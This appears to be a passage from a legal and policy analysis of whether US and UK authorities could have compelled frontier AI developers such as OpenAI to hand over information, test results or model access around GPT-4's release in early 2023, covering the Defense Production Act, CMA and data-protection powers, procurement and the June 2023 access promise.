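The argument about emergencies is weak as a reading of section 705, which does not mention them. Congress also amended the section in 2003 to say that it covers studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department relied on this amendment in its proposed rule, arguing that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know which companies were building such models and how reliable and secure the models were. It also wanted to be prepared in case an enemy used them to develop weapons.

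This reasoning is plausible, although the department published it more than ten months after the order. The Institute for Law & AI considered the public arguments against the duty "legally dubious", but it found two things unusual. Earlier surveys covered an industry at a single point in time, while AI companies would have to report indefinitely. And in 1992 President George H.W. Bush had said that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on Americans who owned and worked in businesses. His remark was not binding, but it shows that the objection predated the dispute over AI and did not come only from Biden's opponents.

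A one-time survey in early 2023 would have been easier to defend than the duty Biden created, because it would have resembled the department's earlier studies and no agency had adequate data on frontier models. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, no court had ruled on the duty and the proposed rule had not taken effect.

Officials could also have claimed that the word "property" in section 705 let them inspect GPT-4 on OpenAI's own computers. They would have had to show that the inspection served national defence, and a judge might well have thought that Congress had factories and warehouses in mind. Under the order, the government asked who held the weights but did not ask to examine them, so it left this reading untested even while using section 705 more aggressively than before.

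### Could the president have ordered OpenAI to supply GPT-4?

Another part of the Defense Production Act, Title I, covers the supply of goods and services. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Hegseth probably meant Title I, and explains which demands it would support.

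The best-established power lets the government require a company to fulfil a government contract before its other orders. The government uses it regularly, including for software. In March 2023 an agency with a defence purpose could probably have used it to skip OpenAI's waiting list for GPT-4. The agency would then have had the same product as any other customer, with the same refusals.

To test what the model knew, the agency would have wanted the base model or an early version that still answered dangerous questions. OpenAI sold neither. Rozenshtein notes that the law does not clearly allow the government to demand a product that a company does not supply, and that the regulations normally let companies reject such orders. Officials could have argued that the early version was the same service on different terms. Their case would have been even weaker if they had asked OpenAI to train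 a special version.

The two main alternatives to the Defense Production Act, a law on foreign economic emergencies and the Communications Act of 1934, were no better. A 2026 Lawfare article shortlisted all three as ways a president might make companies submit their models for vetting, and found the two alternatives easy to dismiss.

### Competition, privacy and takeover law in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can compel companies to provide documents and information when it opens a formal market study, a merger inquiry or an enforcement case. Its 2023 review of foundation models does not seem to have been any of these. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), which opened the review on 4 May, describes plans to send "short information requests" to AI laboratories and others, hold meetings and read existing research, but mentions no power to make anyone reply.

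A developer could probably have ignored these requests without penalty, although it might have worried that ignoring them would encourage the CMA to open a formal inquiry. The CMA said the review would help it decide whether to look further. It had also excluded questions about AI alignment, except where they affected consumers, so the review would not have covered weapons or hacking even if the CMA had had stronger powers.

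The CMA had no general power to test a model, even in a formal case. Hayter told the House of Lords in October 2023 that it could not require a business to enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the outputs. The CMA wanted this power to detect illegal behaviour, design remedies and check that companies followed them. Companies were also reluctant to describe their training data in enough detail, and access to an API could be hard to get, especially if a company had built it only for its own use.

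This gap mattered less for a public product, because CMA staff could prompt ChatGPT like anyone else. But they could not choose which version they tested, reach an unreleased model, or find out how the company's system behaved for other customers.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* later filled part of the gap. It created a regime for very large technology companies that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designates as having "strategic market status". The *CMA AI strategic update* (2024) explains that the CMA would be able to observe these companies' systems and, where appropriate, test them. The regime came into force in January 2025.

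This power would have been of little use for testing frontier models in early 2023. It applies only to companies with a turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, which would have included Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The tests have to serve the digital markets regime, and the CMA can't use the power in ordinary competition and consumer cases. Hayter expected the CMA mostly to review companies' own plans for checking their language models, rather than audit the models itself.

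The Information Commissioner had stronger powers in one respect. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send an information notice, which requires an organisation to answer questions, or an assessment notice, which lets the Commissioner's staff enter premises, examine documents and equipment, interview people and watch the organisation process personal data. An organisation that fails to comply risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

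An assessment notice came closer than any other UK power to allowing the inspection of a model. If a company's staff asked a chatbot about a named person, the chatbot would process personal data to answer, so the Commissioner could have made a good case for watching. But this argument applies only to questions about privacy. A test of whether the model could explain how to make a nerve agent would normally involve no personal data. It would also have been much easier to inspect premises in London, where DeepMind was based, than in San Francisco, where OpenAI was.

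Italy showed how much pressure privacy law could put on a foreign developer. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority, acting under the EU law from which the UK's rules derive, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded quickly, withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and changing its privacy information and controls, but the authority did not get better access to GPT-4.

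The National Security and Investment Act 2021 looks more promising because it covers AI and national security. Ministers can examine a takeover, demand information about it and impose conditions. The act also covers some purchases of assets, including software and algorithms, so it could have covered a sale of model weights. If a foreign buyer had tried to take over a British AI company in 2023, ministers might have made access for government testers a condition of the deal, provided they could show that national security required it.

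But ministers could use the act only if there was a deal to examine, and training or releasing a powerful model such as GPT-4 was not a deal. The act also did not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, because it reaches back only to deals made since November 2020.

### What could a government get as a customer?

After GPT-4's release, a department could apply for an ordinary API account, but it had to accept OpenAI's terms. In March 2023, these banned customers from trying to discover the underlying components of OpenAI's models and from using the outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's usage policies also banned weapons development and generating malware.

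These rules made sense for the public but got in the way of testers. An official who asked GPT-4 for malware to see whether it would comply would have violated the policy. The ban on competing models could have caused trouble for a team that wanted to train its own model on GPT-4's answers. OpenAI might have been happy to make an exception for a government, and suspending a government's account would have been embarrassing, but the official would still have needed permission from the company whose product they were testing.

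Either government could have used its purchasing power to negotiate access. The UK taskforce's £100 million was partly for public service procurement, so it could have refused to buy from developers that did not allow testing. In the US, the president can set policies for federal purchasing if they have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. The Institute for Law & AI describes this standard as lenient and suggests in a memo that federal contracts could require independent experts to certify a model before its release.

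A developer can turn down a government contract. OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on government customers in early 2023, so they could easily have refused conditions they disliked. A contract would have worked better for getting modest help, such as a testing account and permission to break the usage policy, than for forcing a reluctant company to reveal an unreleased model.

### The June 2023 promise

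The UK government got its first public promise of special access by asking developers for it. On 12 June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The UK therefore had no such promise for nearly all of early 2023.

The phrase "early or priority access" left the companies a lot of freedom. Early access suggests testing a model before its public release, but priority access could mean only getting a product already on sale sooner than other customers. Because Sunak said "or", a company could have kept its word by quickly approving a few API accounts. He did not say which versions the testers would get, how long they would have, or whether they could fine-tune the models.

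By September the Frontier AI Taskforce was describing the same promise as "deep model access", and said its researchers would not be constrained in their work on evaluations. It was recruiting at the time, so it had a reason to make the access sound generous. The government had not published a contract containing the promise, and a company that broke it would not have faced a penalty under UK law, though it would have risked its reputation and its relations with ministers.

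Access before release came slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor, models to test before release. That June, a year after Sunak's speech, Anthropic said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. Later in 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The promise therefore produced some access, but it did not give the UK a right to test any particular model by a set date.

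### Missing law or unused law?

The US government had the legal authority to compel developers to provide documents, answers and old test results, but did not use it. The Commerce Department later took 88 days to issue a compulsory survey after Biden's order. At that pace, a survey begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 would have gone out on 26 February 2023, 16 days before the release of GPT-4. The department already had general approval for its industry surveys, and it later planned to use that approval for AI reporting.

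OpenAI's red teamers had been at work since August, so officials could have requested the questions and scores that OpenAI left out of its system card, and information about any pass mark it had set for release. They might not have had full replies by 14 March, since the 2024 proposal allowed 30 days. They would also have needed to know that GPT-4 existed, or to ask in general terms about unreleased models. In 2022 somebody would have had to write the list of subjects to ask about, which the department could copy from the executive order in 2024.

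The UK had fewer unused legal powers than the US. Its privacy regulator could have demanded answers about personal data, and the CMA could have opened a formal market study, but neither had a reason within its remit to ask about pathogens or cyberattacks. Ministers could have asked Parliament for a general power to question AI developers, but in the March 2023 white paper they chose to leave AI to existing regulators.

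The main obstacle to compelling new tests or access to the model itself was legal. The CMA said plainly that it could not order a company to run the CMA's prompts. American officials could have tried a bold reading of section 705, but OpenAI could have challenged it in court, and GPT-4 would probably have been on sale long before the case ended.

A government did not need the legal power to compel access in order to start testing models. The Alignment Research Center had no such power, and it tested early versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI let it. But OpenAI also set the limits of those tests, and a government that relied on voluntary access would have had to accept similar limits.
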